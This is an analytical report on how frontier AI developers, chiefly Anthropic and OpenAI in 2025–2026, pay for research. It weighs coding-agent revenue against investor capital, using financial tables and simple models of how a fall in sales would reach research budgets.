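# Customer Revenue and Investor Capital as Sources of Funding for Autonomous AI

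## How AI developers pay for new models, and what would make revenue necessary

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two largest whose main business is selling AI. Google, Meta and SpaceX train such models alongside other businesses. Coding agents are a growing part of what developers sell. These AI systems carry out software tasks over many steps, such as editing files and running tests, with little human direction. Businesses pay for these agents, and developers spend part of the money on training more capable and more autonomous ones.

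Training new models may not depend on what businesses pay for coding agents. Investors paid for AI research long before there was much to sell, and governments and rich technology companies have their own reasons to fund it. If businesses spent much less on coding agents, development might slow down, or someone else might pay for it.

### What the money buys

The largest cost is compute, or computing power. Research compute goes into experiments and training new models, while serving compute runs finished models for customers. Most research compute is spent outside the final training run that produces a released model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found that final runs were a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Companies at the frontier have many plausible research directions and must pay for many experiments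 to learn which ideas work. A developer short of money can therefore drop experiments without cancelling a model, though it will learn more slowly.

Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI based its estimates for Anthropic on press reports of the company's own projections, and calls them somewhat speculative.

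| $ millions | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with all other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

Research compute accounted for 42% of Anthropic's spending, 45% of MiniMax's and 59% of Z.ai's. Serving compute varied far more, from 3% at Z.ai to 28% at Anthropic, because it grows with the number of customers and how much they use the models. OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving, according to Epoch AI.

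Developers also pay to license text and to hire specialists who write and grade training examples. None of the three breakdowns lists these data costs separately, so they are hard for outsiders to estimate.

### Where the money comes from

Customers pay by subscription or according to how much AI they use. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, described Anthropic's income as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A customer who pays by use can cut the bill within weeks.

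Developers usually quote their sales as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, such as one month's sales times twelve. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. These figures are projections that the companies had not yet earned in full. The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of AI through a cloud company, Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI books only its cut. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the industry analyst Patience (2026) puts that cut at about 20 cents.

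A developer has to fund research from what remains after it has paid to serve its customers. That remainder, as a share of revenue, is the gross margin, which Rolfes estimated at about 44% for Anthropic. Subtracting research, staff and other running costs as well gives the operating profit or loss. Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash its business brings in. Net profit or loss, the bottom line of the accounts, can be misleading. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that the $80 billion net loss Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 came mostly from accounting rules that treat a rise in the value of its convertible notes as a cost, while the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash.

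When a company sells new shares, it raises cash it never has to repay, but its existing owners are left with a smaller stake. The company's valuation is the share price times the number of shares. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gave the valuation as $1.5 trillion. Only the new shares in such an offering raise money the company can spend on research. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company would sell 801 million new shares, while existing holders would sell another 24 million and keep the proceeds.

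Unlike shareholders, lenders expect repayment on a schedule whether or not the research succeeds. Convertible notes combine debt and equity, since they are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. A parent company can also fund AI development. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising income, and their AI researchers need to persuade only their own management.

Supplier financing is investment or credit that an AI developer gets from a company that sells it chips or computing power. Amazon and Google, for example, both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Developers' payments to these suppliers can be very large. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs were payments to Microsoft, one of its main investors.

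### The test for a binding input

An input is binding if reducing it would reduce or delay the result because nothing else would replace it in time. If businesses spent less on coding agents, other money might replace the lost revenue soon enough to keep the development of new models on schedule. In that case, coding revenue helps the developer but is not necessary.

Customer revenue is necessary if, without it, other money would not arrive soon enough to keep a developer on course. The timing of that money matters as much as its availability. If new investors arrive a year after a developer has cancelled its experiments, they can restore its budget, but the developer has still lost a year of work. Staying on course also requires more than staying in business. A company that survives by halving its research has lost an input that limits its progress, even if it never misses a payment.

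The share of a developer's costs that revenue covers can overstate or understate how much the developer needs that revenue. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts reported by Fortune (2026), so customers covered about 38% of its costs. Revenue had also grown three and a half times in a year. If investors supplied the rest because of that growth, the 38% understates OpenAI's need for customers, because without them it would also have raised much less from investors.

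Conversely, a developer that pays every bill out of sales could lose a large part of those sales without delaying a model if it had enough savings. Anthropic is close to this case. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in October 2026, before its public offering. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for that quarter. At that rate, the $131 billion would last nearly two years without any customers, but Anthropic's costs are rising fast, so the money would run out sooner.

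Revenue can also be necessary for one company but not for the field as a whole. AI companies raised more than $200 billion in 2025, about half of all technology funding, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet of 14 companies that had looked like leaders in generative AI two years earlier, nine had stalled, and most of those outside the leading group had raised no more money or had changed strategy once it was clear that they couldn't keep up. If losing coding revenue left one developer unable to compete, its investors might move their money to a rival, and frontier models would still arrive at about the same time.

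Whether developers need coding revenue to pay for new models matters for safety because it determines whether cautious customers could slow the development of autonomous systems. Banks and hospitals, for example, might refuse to buy agents that act without supervision, or insist on versions that stop for human approval. If developers couldn't replace the lost coding revenue, they would run fewer experiments and release new models later, even without a new law. If they could replace it, the refusal would still protect the banks' and hospitals' own systems, but whoever supplied the replacement money would control the pace of development. Customers might also change what developers build without changing how fast they build it. Some organizations have already cut back on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of its cost, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics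 Of Enterprise AI* predicted that Anthropic would respond by favoring cost efficiency over new capability in the near term.

### How a fall in sales reaches the research budget

AI developers can spend whatever revenue is left after the cost of serving customers on research. Revenue also helps them raise money, because investors and lenders treat today's sales as evidence of what a developer will earn later, and use that evidence to decide how much money to supply and on what terms. A dollar of revenue can therefore allow a developer to spend more than a dollar.

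A toy model makes the difference concrete. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real company. Let R be a developer's yearly revenue and m its gross margin. Investors value the company at k times its revenue, and each year it sells new shares worth a fraction d of that valuation. If it spends everything that comes in, its yearly spending on research, staff and everything else apart from serving is

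spending = mR + dkR.

The term mR represents the direct route and dkR the investor route. If m = 0.5, k = 20 and d = 5%, then dk = 1 and spending is 1.5 times revenue. If investors price the company on its revenue, each lost dollar of revenue cuts spending by $1.50, of which 50 cents is lost margin and $1 is lost share sales. If they hold the valuation fixed because they care only about the distant payoff, each lost dollar cuts spending by only 50 cents.

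The table below applies the same arithmetic to a developer that loses $1 billion of its $10 billion in revenue. The last row includes a possibility the formula leaves out: investors may also lower the multiple k, from 20 to 18, because a company with falling sales no longer looks like it is growing.

| $ billions | Revenue | Valuation | From margin | From share sales | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
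| Before the fall | 10 | 200 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Valuation stays fixed | 9 | 200 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 |
| Valuation falls with revenue | 9 | 180 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| Multiple falls too | 9 | 162 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

In the last row the loss of one dollar of revenue removes $2.40 of spending, so $1.50 is not a ceiling.

The values of k and m are realistic for Anthropic in 2026. Its May valuation was about 20 times its run rate of $47 billion. The multiple at the November offering was about 19, based on the research firm Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run rate at the end of October. Patience put the gross margin at roughly 50%. But the value of d is too low, because Anthropic sold nearly 7% of itself in May and a little over 5% in November, or about 12% in one year. With d = 12% and k = 20, a lost dollar of revenue would reduce spending by $2.90 if investors valued the company in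 proportion to its revenue.

That figure overstates the danger, because Anthropic did not spend what it raised. The model leaves out savings, and a developer with a large reserve can maintain its research budget for a while even if revenue and share sales both fall. A developer can also sell a larger share of itself. In the third row of the table, selling 5.8% of the company instead of 5% would bring total spending back to $15 billion. This would slightly reduce existing owners' stakes without cutting research, if investors were willing to buy at that price.

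For the direct route, m = 0.5 assumes that when customers leave, the developer stops paying for the compute that served them, but often it can't. About 70% of the $630 billion in compute contracts that Tully counted at Anthropic are non-cancellable, so the company pays whether or not it uses the capacity. In that case, a lost dollar of revenue costs the developer nearly a full dollar. But researchers could use the chips that no longer serve customers, so a fall in sales might leave a developer with less money but more research compute, for some months at least.

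OpenAI's fundraising in autumn 2026 is weak evidence that revenue strongly influences how investors value AI companies. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relayed that the company's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That autumn, OpenAI cut the target of a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and still struggled to fill it, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). The evidence is weak because AI shares were falling generally at the time, and investors also complained about opaque accounts and how fast OpenAI burned cash.

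### Would investors pay without the customers?

One view is that paying customers sustain frontier development. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, that revenue and the investment it motivates pay for more compute, and more compute produces better AI. If Anthropic doesn't keep making money on its current trajectory, Rolfes told Morningstar, "there's no way they'll be able to afford the additional compute" that it needs for bigger markets. In December 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", a remark that Fortune (2026) recalled when the company filed to go public.

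None of these statements quite amounts to a claim that coding revenue is binding. You and Bye describe how the loop runs but don't say what would happen to research if customers dropped out. Rolfes is talking largely about the compute Anthropic would need to serve ten times as many customers, and it would need less of that compute if it had fewer customers. Amodei was stating a preference about how to run a business.

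The opposing position is that investors, states and large technology companies would pay for the same development anyway, because the expected prize is so large. On this view current sales set a floor under what a developer can spend, and the ceiling depends on what it can raise. OpenAI argues from something like this position. When its growth stalled, a spokesman answered that the company was "still in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential" of AI, which is an appeal to the future size of the market. (The same statement went on to mention fast-growing advertising sales, so OpenAI was not resting its case on the prize alone.)

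OpenAI's finances support this view better than its press statements do. Its revenue was about $28 million in 2022. In 2024 it spent $7.81 billion on research and development and had revenue of $3.7 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*. TechSpot reports that it spent $19.18 billion on research in 2025, again more than its entire revenue. Customers could not have paid for all that research even if serving them had cost nothing. Other organizations also have a lot of AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a cloud company or a state that wanted frontier models badly enough could start with existing hardware.

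But the amounts investors could supply in 2024 may not indicate whether they could meet developers' needs now. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found that the capital going to frontier companies was growing by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 each year, and warned that its availability could become a significant constraint. Replacing $1 billion of lost revenue in 2023 would have taken a large but ordinary investment. Few institutions could replace $50 billion a year, and fewer would do so for a company that had just lost its customers.

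The two positions are close, because the return most investors expect is itself future revenue. At 20 times revenue and a 50% margin, a buyer of the whole company would need 40 years to recover the price if sales stayed flat and the company spent nothing on research. Investors pay such a price for the sales they expect later, and current sales are some of the best evidence they have. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI. The people who bought $81.3 billion of its shares could consider both that plan and revenue that had grown more than tenfold in a year, and we can't tell from the sale alone which of the two they were paying for.

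The effect of a fall in coding revenue on funding therefore depends a good deal on why customers left. If the agents did not do useful work, investors would have reason to doubt the eventual payoff too, and each lost dollar of revenue could reduce a developer's spending by $1.50 or more. If the agents worked but customers did not yet trust them to act alone, investors could reasonably expect demand to return once controls improved. The developer's valuation might then barely change, in which case each lost dollar would reduce spending by little more than the 50 cents that customers had contributed directly.

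## Anthropic: coding sales that came to cover the cost of research

Of the large developers' accounts, Anthropic's best support the view that customers pay for frontier research. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, many of which buy coding agents, and in 2026 its sales began to cover its costs. Yet it has raised more than $250 billion from investors, most of it in 2026. How much Anthropic needed its customers therefore depends on whether those investors were attracted by its sales.

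### Which came first, the capital or the sales

Researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, the first funding round raised $124 million that May for research into reliable and steerable AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Anthropic had nothing to sell yet, so its backers can't have been responding to sales. Patience puts the company's revenue run rate at only $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion that December.

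The table below compares Anthropic's valuation at each later step with the nearest known run rate. The July 2025 figure comes from Asplund's *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, and the others come from Patience and Sacra.

| Date | Valuation, $ billions | Run rate, $ billions | Valuation divided by run rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 61.5 | 1 (December 2024) | 62 |
| September 2025 | 183 | 5 (July 2025) | 37 |
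| February 2026 | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| May 2026 | 965 | 47 | 21 |
| November 2026 | 1,500 | 80 (October 2026) | 19 |

The first two multiples are somewhat too high, because sales grew in the months between the two dates.

Anthropic raised capital in March 2025 at a price of roughly 60 times revenue, before sales of Claude Code could have justified it. The product had been out for about a month, as an early test version. Anthropic also needed the money, since in the first nine months of 2025 it had revenue of $2.5 billion and spent $4.4 billion on compute alone.

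It is harder to tell whether sales or investment came first in September 2025, when Anthropic raised $13 billion. Its revenue run rate had grown about fivefold since December and its valuation had tripled since March, so investors were probably reacting to sales. But those sales did not yet pay for the research. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic still earned only about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute.

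Sales growth clearly led investment in 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February, after its run rate had gone from $9 billion to $14 billion in about six weeks. The run rate then reached $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April, and had passed $47 billion by the time Anthropic raised another $65 billion at the end of May. The February money can't have paid for that growth, because Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year, and the company spent little on equipment. The February round may have helped less directly, by persuading cloud companies that Anthropic could pay for more capacity.

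Run rates are easy to inflate, but later accounts support these figures. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, or about $68 billion annualized, which is between the run rates of $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October.

The valuation rose 24-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, while the run rate rose about 80-fold, so investors were not applying the fixed multiple of sales that the toy model assumed. In early 2025 they paid for growth that had not happened yet, and part of the later growth only caught up with the price. From May to November 2026 the valuation rose by 55% and the run rate by 70%, so the price rose more closely in line with sales. The early investors apparently would have paid without the coding customers, but that is much harder to say of the later investors, who supplied most of the money.

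### What the prospectus showed

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, which a company must publish with its accounts before it can sell shares to the American public. It added third-quarter figures a week later. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year. About $13.1 billion of it, or 80%, came from businesses that pay by use. Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion.

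According to Tully, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash over those six months, and the company spent only $482 million of it on equipment. Sacra reports that operations used $2 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025 but brought in $6.6 billion in the same months of 2026.

Anthropic measures the change with a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all spending on compute and infrastructure, including for research. The table gives the ratio by period. The compute figures for the last quarter of 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from published totals and ratios.

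| Period | Revenue, $ billions | Compute and infrastructure, $ billions | Revenue per dollar of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–September 2025 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 0.58 |
| October–December 2025 | 2.0 | about 3.0 | about 0.7 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | about 3.4 | about 1.4 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

Sales first covered the whole compute bill in early 2026. In the second quarter they covered every operating cost, including staff, and left a profit of $974 million.

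Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew almost sixfold while its spending on compute less than doubled. Most of the growth therefore came from earning more per chip. Anthropic could have achieved this with more efficient models or by moving chips from researchers to paying customers, and these figures can't distinguish between the two. If it did move chips, then for a few months coding customers were paying for research while also using some of the chips that research would otherwise have had.

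The ratio fell again in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it bought $5 billion of compute, about half the quarter's total, on short-term contracts that cost much more than its multi-year ones. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, but this included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The figures for six and nine months imply that operations brought in another $2.7 billion of cash in the third quarter. Customer revenue still covered the costs, but left a smaller surplus relative to sales.

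Kahn notes that many customers can leave with little or no notice, so the company has been offering discounts to those who commit to a minimum spend over several years. According to Sacra, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, which is less than it earned in the quarter ending that month.

### Checking the $9.7 billion research bill

Kahn also reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, which conflicts with the other figures. Adding the $2.4 billion for serving customers would bring the compute bill to at least $12.1 billion, and revenue per dollar of compute to no more than 1.35. But that ratio was about 1.4 in the first quarter and 2.08 in the second, so the half-year average must be between them.

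EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for the half-year, covering both research and customers. Revenue was 1.82 times that total, which is consistent with the quarterly ratios. Because the total includes research computing, revenue also exceeded the cost of research computing alone.

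The $9.7 billion is most likely the whole research and development budget, including researchers' salaries and shares. Anthropic's operating costs for the half-year were about $17 billion (revenue plus an operating loss of $693 million). Subtracting $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving customers leaves about $4.9 billion for sales, administration and other costs, which is plausible for a company growing this fast.

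Subtracting the $2.4 billion for customers from the $8.945 billion total leaves roughly $6.5 billion for research compute. This estimate is too low if the $2.4 billion includes costs other than compute, such as payment processing, and too high if Anthropic records the cost of serving free users elsewhere.

The $2.4 billion figure is also somewhat doubtful. It implies a gross margin of about 85%, while analysts writing before the prospectus had estimated 44% to 50%. Kahn says this cost rose 135% in a year, which puts it at about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. The cost of serving AI would then have fallen from 88 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 to 15 cents in 2026. More efficient models could explain much of that drop, but accounting choices may explain some of it too. For example, Anthropic may record the cut that cloud companies take as a selling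 expense. Sacra warns that the compute ratio doesn't establish a gross margin either.

If 85% is roughly correct, customers matter more to the research budget than in the toy model. Each lost dollar of sales then leaves Anthropic with 85 cents less to spend on research, rather than 50, even before investors react.

### How much of the revenue is coding

Anthropic's accounts divide revenue by how customers pay, not by what they use Claude for, so any figure for coding revenue is an estimate that combines several partial ones.

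The firmest figures for coding revenue are Claude Code's own sales. Asplund estimated them at a run rate of $400 million in July 2025, or 8% of the company's total. Rolfes told Morningstar that they had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, about 18% of the $14 billion run rate at the time. He called Claude Code the biggest driver of growth. Both figures predate most of Anthropic's revenue. If Claude Code stayed at 18%, it brought in about $6 billion of the company's $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026. If its share kept rising at the same pace, it would have reached about 28% by September.

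Anthropic also sells to companies that make other coding tools. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, both let programmers use Claude and pay Anthropic for what their users consume. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%. Even if all five make coding tools, the largest makers of these tools together account for about a quarter of revenue at most, and probably much less. That share may be shrinking. The five largest customers made up only 21% of revenue in the third quarter, and Cursor has built one of its own models, Composer 2.5, on an open Chinese model that it can run without paying Anthropic.

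Other businesses connect Claude to their own software and pay by use. Some write code this way, while others run customer service or review contracts, and outsiders cannot tell from the bills which they are doing.

A survey offers another way to the answer. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes how Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, questioned 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025. The survey put Anthropic's share at 40% of what businesses spend on language models and 54% of the coding category. Let c be coding's share of all business spending on language models. Coding's share of Anthropic's business revenue is then

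0.54c / 0.40 = 1.35c.

Coding makes up 45% of Anthropic's business revenue if it is a third of the market, and 68% if it is half. These estimates depend heavily on the survey. Inter.capital, an investment site, puts Anthropic's share of business coding as low as 42%, which would reduce them to 35% and 53%.

The prospectus contains a strong hint that coding dominates revenue. Users of Claude Enterprise, the version for large organizations, who do not write code spend on average less than $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If all of them spent $75 a month, Deloitte would pay about $420 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Office workers on these plans can't account for much of the usage revenue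 unless there are tens of millions of them.

Coding agents can bring in far more revenue per person because they don't depend on someone typing each request. An agent may call the model many times during one task, and the customer pays for every call. This probably helps explain why existing customers' spending grew so fast. Before the prospectus, PitchBook (2026) had estimated that customers spent about 1.4 times as much as a year earlier, but the prospectus put the figure at about nine times.

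Together, this evidence suggests that coding supplies between 30% and 70% of Anthropic's revenue. The low end is based on Claude Code's February share of revenue and the assumption that coding tools account for half of what the five largest customers pay. The high end is based on the assumptions that Claude Code kept growing faster than the company, that all five of those customers make coding tools, and that a good part of the remaining usage revenue is also for code. Half is a reasonable working figure and would put coding revenue at about $17 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but nothing published so far rules out either end.

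Some of this money is easy to count twice. Programmers can pay for Claude Code by subscription or by usage, so adding Claude Code's sales to the share of subscription revenue that comes from coding counts the subscribers twice. If a programmer pays Cursor $20 and Cursor passes $15 to Anthropic, the two companies report $35 of revenue between them, but the programmer has spent only $20. Microsoft complicates the count further because it both uses Claude in GitHub Copilot and resells Claude through its cloud.

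The line between coding and other work is also blurring. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, and according to the prospectus, customers adopted it faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage. If that continues, coding's share of revenue will fall even while coding sales grow.

If coding made up half of revenue, first-half coding sales were $8.1 billion. Subtracting half the cost of serving customers leaves $6.9 billion, slightly more than the estimated $6.5 billion spent on research compute. At 30% of revenue, coding would have left $4.2 billion, about two-thirds of the research compute bill. At 70%, it would have left $9.7 billion, enough for the entire research budget, including salaries. These figures show that coding sales had become large enough to cover the cost, but not that coding customers in particular paid for research, since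 other customers' money could equally have paid for it.

### $141 billion raised, $131 billion unspent

By Mowshowitz's count, then, Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Sacra's profile puts total funding at about $125 billion, but that count looks incomplete because it is less than the cash Anthropic held, which is unlikely for a company that had lost money for years. One natural conclusion is that customers, rather than investors, have paid for almost all of Anthropic's spending.

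It is roughly true that coding sales covered the cost of Anthropic's research in 2026, but not in earlier years. Sacra's figures put cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion at the end of September, about $9 billion less than the total raised. Operations had added $6.6 billion since January, so Anthropic must have used up about $15 billion before 2026 began. This estimate is rough because it ignores interest and some equipment purchases. That $15 billion paid for most of the work that produced the first Claude models good enough to sell to programmers, so the later coding revenue depended on it.

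The other $126 billion or so did not pay for research directly, but Anthropic may have needed it to show that it could honor its contracts. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on compute over the coming decades, and a supplier that builds a data center for one customer wants to know that the customer will still be there. Cash that Anthropic never spends can make research cheaper by helping it get multi-year contracts, since the compute it bought on short notice in the third quarter cost far more than compute under those contracts.

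Anthropic may also have raised the money simply because investors were offering a lot of it at a high valuation. Companies often raise more than they need when they can, in case they can't later. If so, the size of the reserve is evidence of investors' mood in early 2026, but very weak evidence of what the research required. Each explanation is probably partly true, and the accounts don't show how much of the $126 billion Anthropic could have done without.

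Whatever the reserve is for, customers played a large part in creating it. Anthropic raised $95 billion of the $141 billion in February and May 2026, when its run rate was more than tripling, mainly because of Claude Code. An investor who cared only about the distant prospect of very powerful AI could have bought shares a year earlier at a small fraction of the price. Some did, but investors put in far more money after sales had grown.

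Anthropic could have paid for its 2026 research out of savings, since its operating costs for the first nine months were only about $34.5 billion. But it probably would not have had those savings without the customers it had already won. A research program of this size therefore very likely depended on coding revenue over a year or two, though not from month to month.

### The November share sale

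Anthropic's public share offering tested how investors would react to slower growth. On October 27 Tully reported that people expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. The third-quarter accounts, published on November 2, showed that revenue grew 47% in three months, after growing 144% in the previous three. Mowshowitz, who had expected the slowdown, attributed it to a period when Claude had fallen behind in practical quality. He wrote that users disliked several Claude models in a row and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Many companies pay for both developers' models and move work to whichever is better, so Anthropic can lose coding revenue even if the field as a whole does not.

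Investors were also growing nervous about AI in general. EconoTimes noted that companies that rent out computing power for AI, including CoreWeave and Nebius, lost more than 30% of their market value in October, while investors compared spending on infrastructure with the revenue it produced. We can't separate the effect of that nervousness from the effect of Anthropic's own figures.

Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78. It then priced them at $83 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*), which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). At the same share count, the original range would have valued it at about $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Buyers were therefore keener than the banks had expected in November, but the valuation was still a quarter below the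 $2 trillion that people had discussed in October. CBS News reported that the shares jumped on November 19, their first day of trading, which suggests that Anthropic could have charged more.

Anthropic (2026) announced the final totals the next day. The sale raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. Early reports gave a total of $81.3 billion because they left out 147 million extra shares, which the banks bought by exercising their option in full. A group of suppliers paid another $26 billion for shares in a separate private sale at the same price.

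Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees, more than the roughly $100 billion Tully had expected when people were still talking about a $2 trillion valuation. It made up for the lower price by selling more shares. Raising that amount took a little under 8% of the company at $1.5 trillion, whereas it would have taken a little under 6% at $2 trillion. The lower valuation therefore diluted existing owners more but did not reduce the money available for research.

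That is good evidence that a developer can absorb a disappointing quarter, but weaker evidence about a fall in coding sales. Anthropic's revenue was still growing by almost half every three months when investors bought the shares. They had marked the company down after its growth slowed, but no one has yet had to value Anthropic while it was losing customers.

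## OpenAI: investors hesitate as revenue growth stalls

Revenue from customers now covers nearly all of Anthropic's costs but less than half of OpenAI's. OpenAI depends on investors for most of the rest, so it is a better case for studying how investors respond when sales disappoint. In October and November 2026, OpenAI's revenue stopped growing while it was trying to sell shares, and it struggled to find buyers.

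### Capital ahead of sales

In March 2025 OpenAI agreed to raise up to $40 billion, most of it from SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. In early 2026 it raised $122 billion, more than nine times its 2025 revenue. Amazon, SoftBank and the chip maker Nvidia promised $110 billion of that. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power and chips to OpenAI, so they had reasons to invest besides the return on their shares.

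The table compares the valuation in each round with OpenAI's run rate. As with Anthropic, the first two ratios are somewhat too high.

| Round | Amount, $ billions | Valuation, $ billions | Run rate, $ billions | Valuation divided by run rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 40 | 300 | 6 (2024) | 50 |
| Early 2026 | 122 | 852 | 20 (2025) | 43 |
| September 2026, first request | 30 | 1,400 | 50 | 28 |
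| Autumn 2026, reduced request | 20 | 1,250 | 50 | 25 |

Investors paid the most per dollar of sales when OpenAI's sales were lowest. The company was not short of cash in early 2026. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, cites figures from the technology news site The Information that put OpenAI's cash burn at $8 billion in 2025. At that rate, $122 billion would have lasted 15 years. Investors were paying for an expansion that had barely begun, and Landymore notes that the company had usually found it easy to raise more than it asked for since the release of ChatGPT.

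This is good evidence that a company can raise capital long before customers cover its costs. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have raised the capital without customers, since investors knew its sales had roughly tripled in each of the two previous years.

### Does more compute produce more revenue?

In a January 2026 post, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, argued that the company's revenue follows its available computing power, and that it would have won customers faster if it had had more computing power in earlier years. Her argument gave investors a reason to pay for computing power before the revenue arrives. She measured computing power by how many gigawatts of electricity the data centers can draw.

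| Year | Computing power, gigawatts | Run rate, $ billions | Run rate per gigawatt, $ billions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | more than 20 | about 10.5 |

If she is right that compute causes revenue, revenue is mostly a result of funding. Investors could make up for lost customers by paying for more chips, which would bring in new customers.

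The three yearly figures, which all roughly triple, fit that argument, but they fit other explanations equally well. OpenAI buys compute to serve the customers it expects to have. If its forecasts are good, compute and sales will rise together even if spare capacity never attracts anyone. Causation could also run the other way, because rising sales help OpenAI raise money for compute. Or a better model could bring in both customers and investors. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research, which serves no customers at the time but may attract them later by improving the models.

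A simple formula shows when Friar's argument should hold. Let D be the amount of computing that customers want to buy at the current price, C the amount OpenAI can supply, and p the price per unit. Then

revenue = p × min(D, C).

When demand (D) exceeds available compute (C), OpenAI has to limit how much customers can use, and each added unit of compute brings in p in revenue. When C exceeds D, an added unit brings in nothing until a better model, a lower price or a new use raises demand.

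Anthropic's accounts show that revenue need not grow in proportion to compute. Its revenue per dollar of compute more than tripled in about a year, while OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt held steady for three years.

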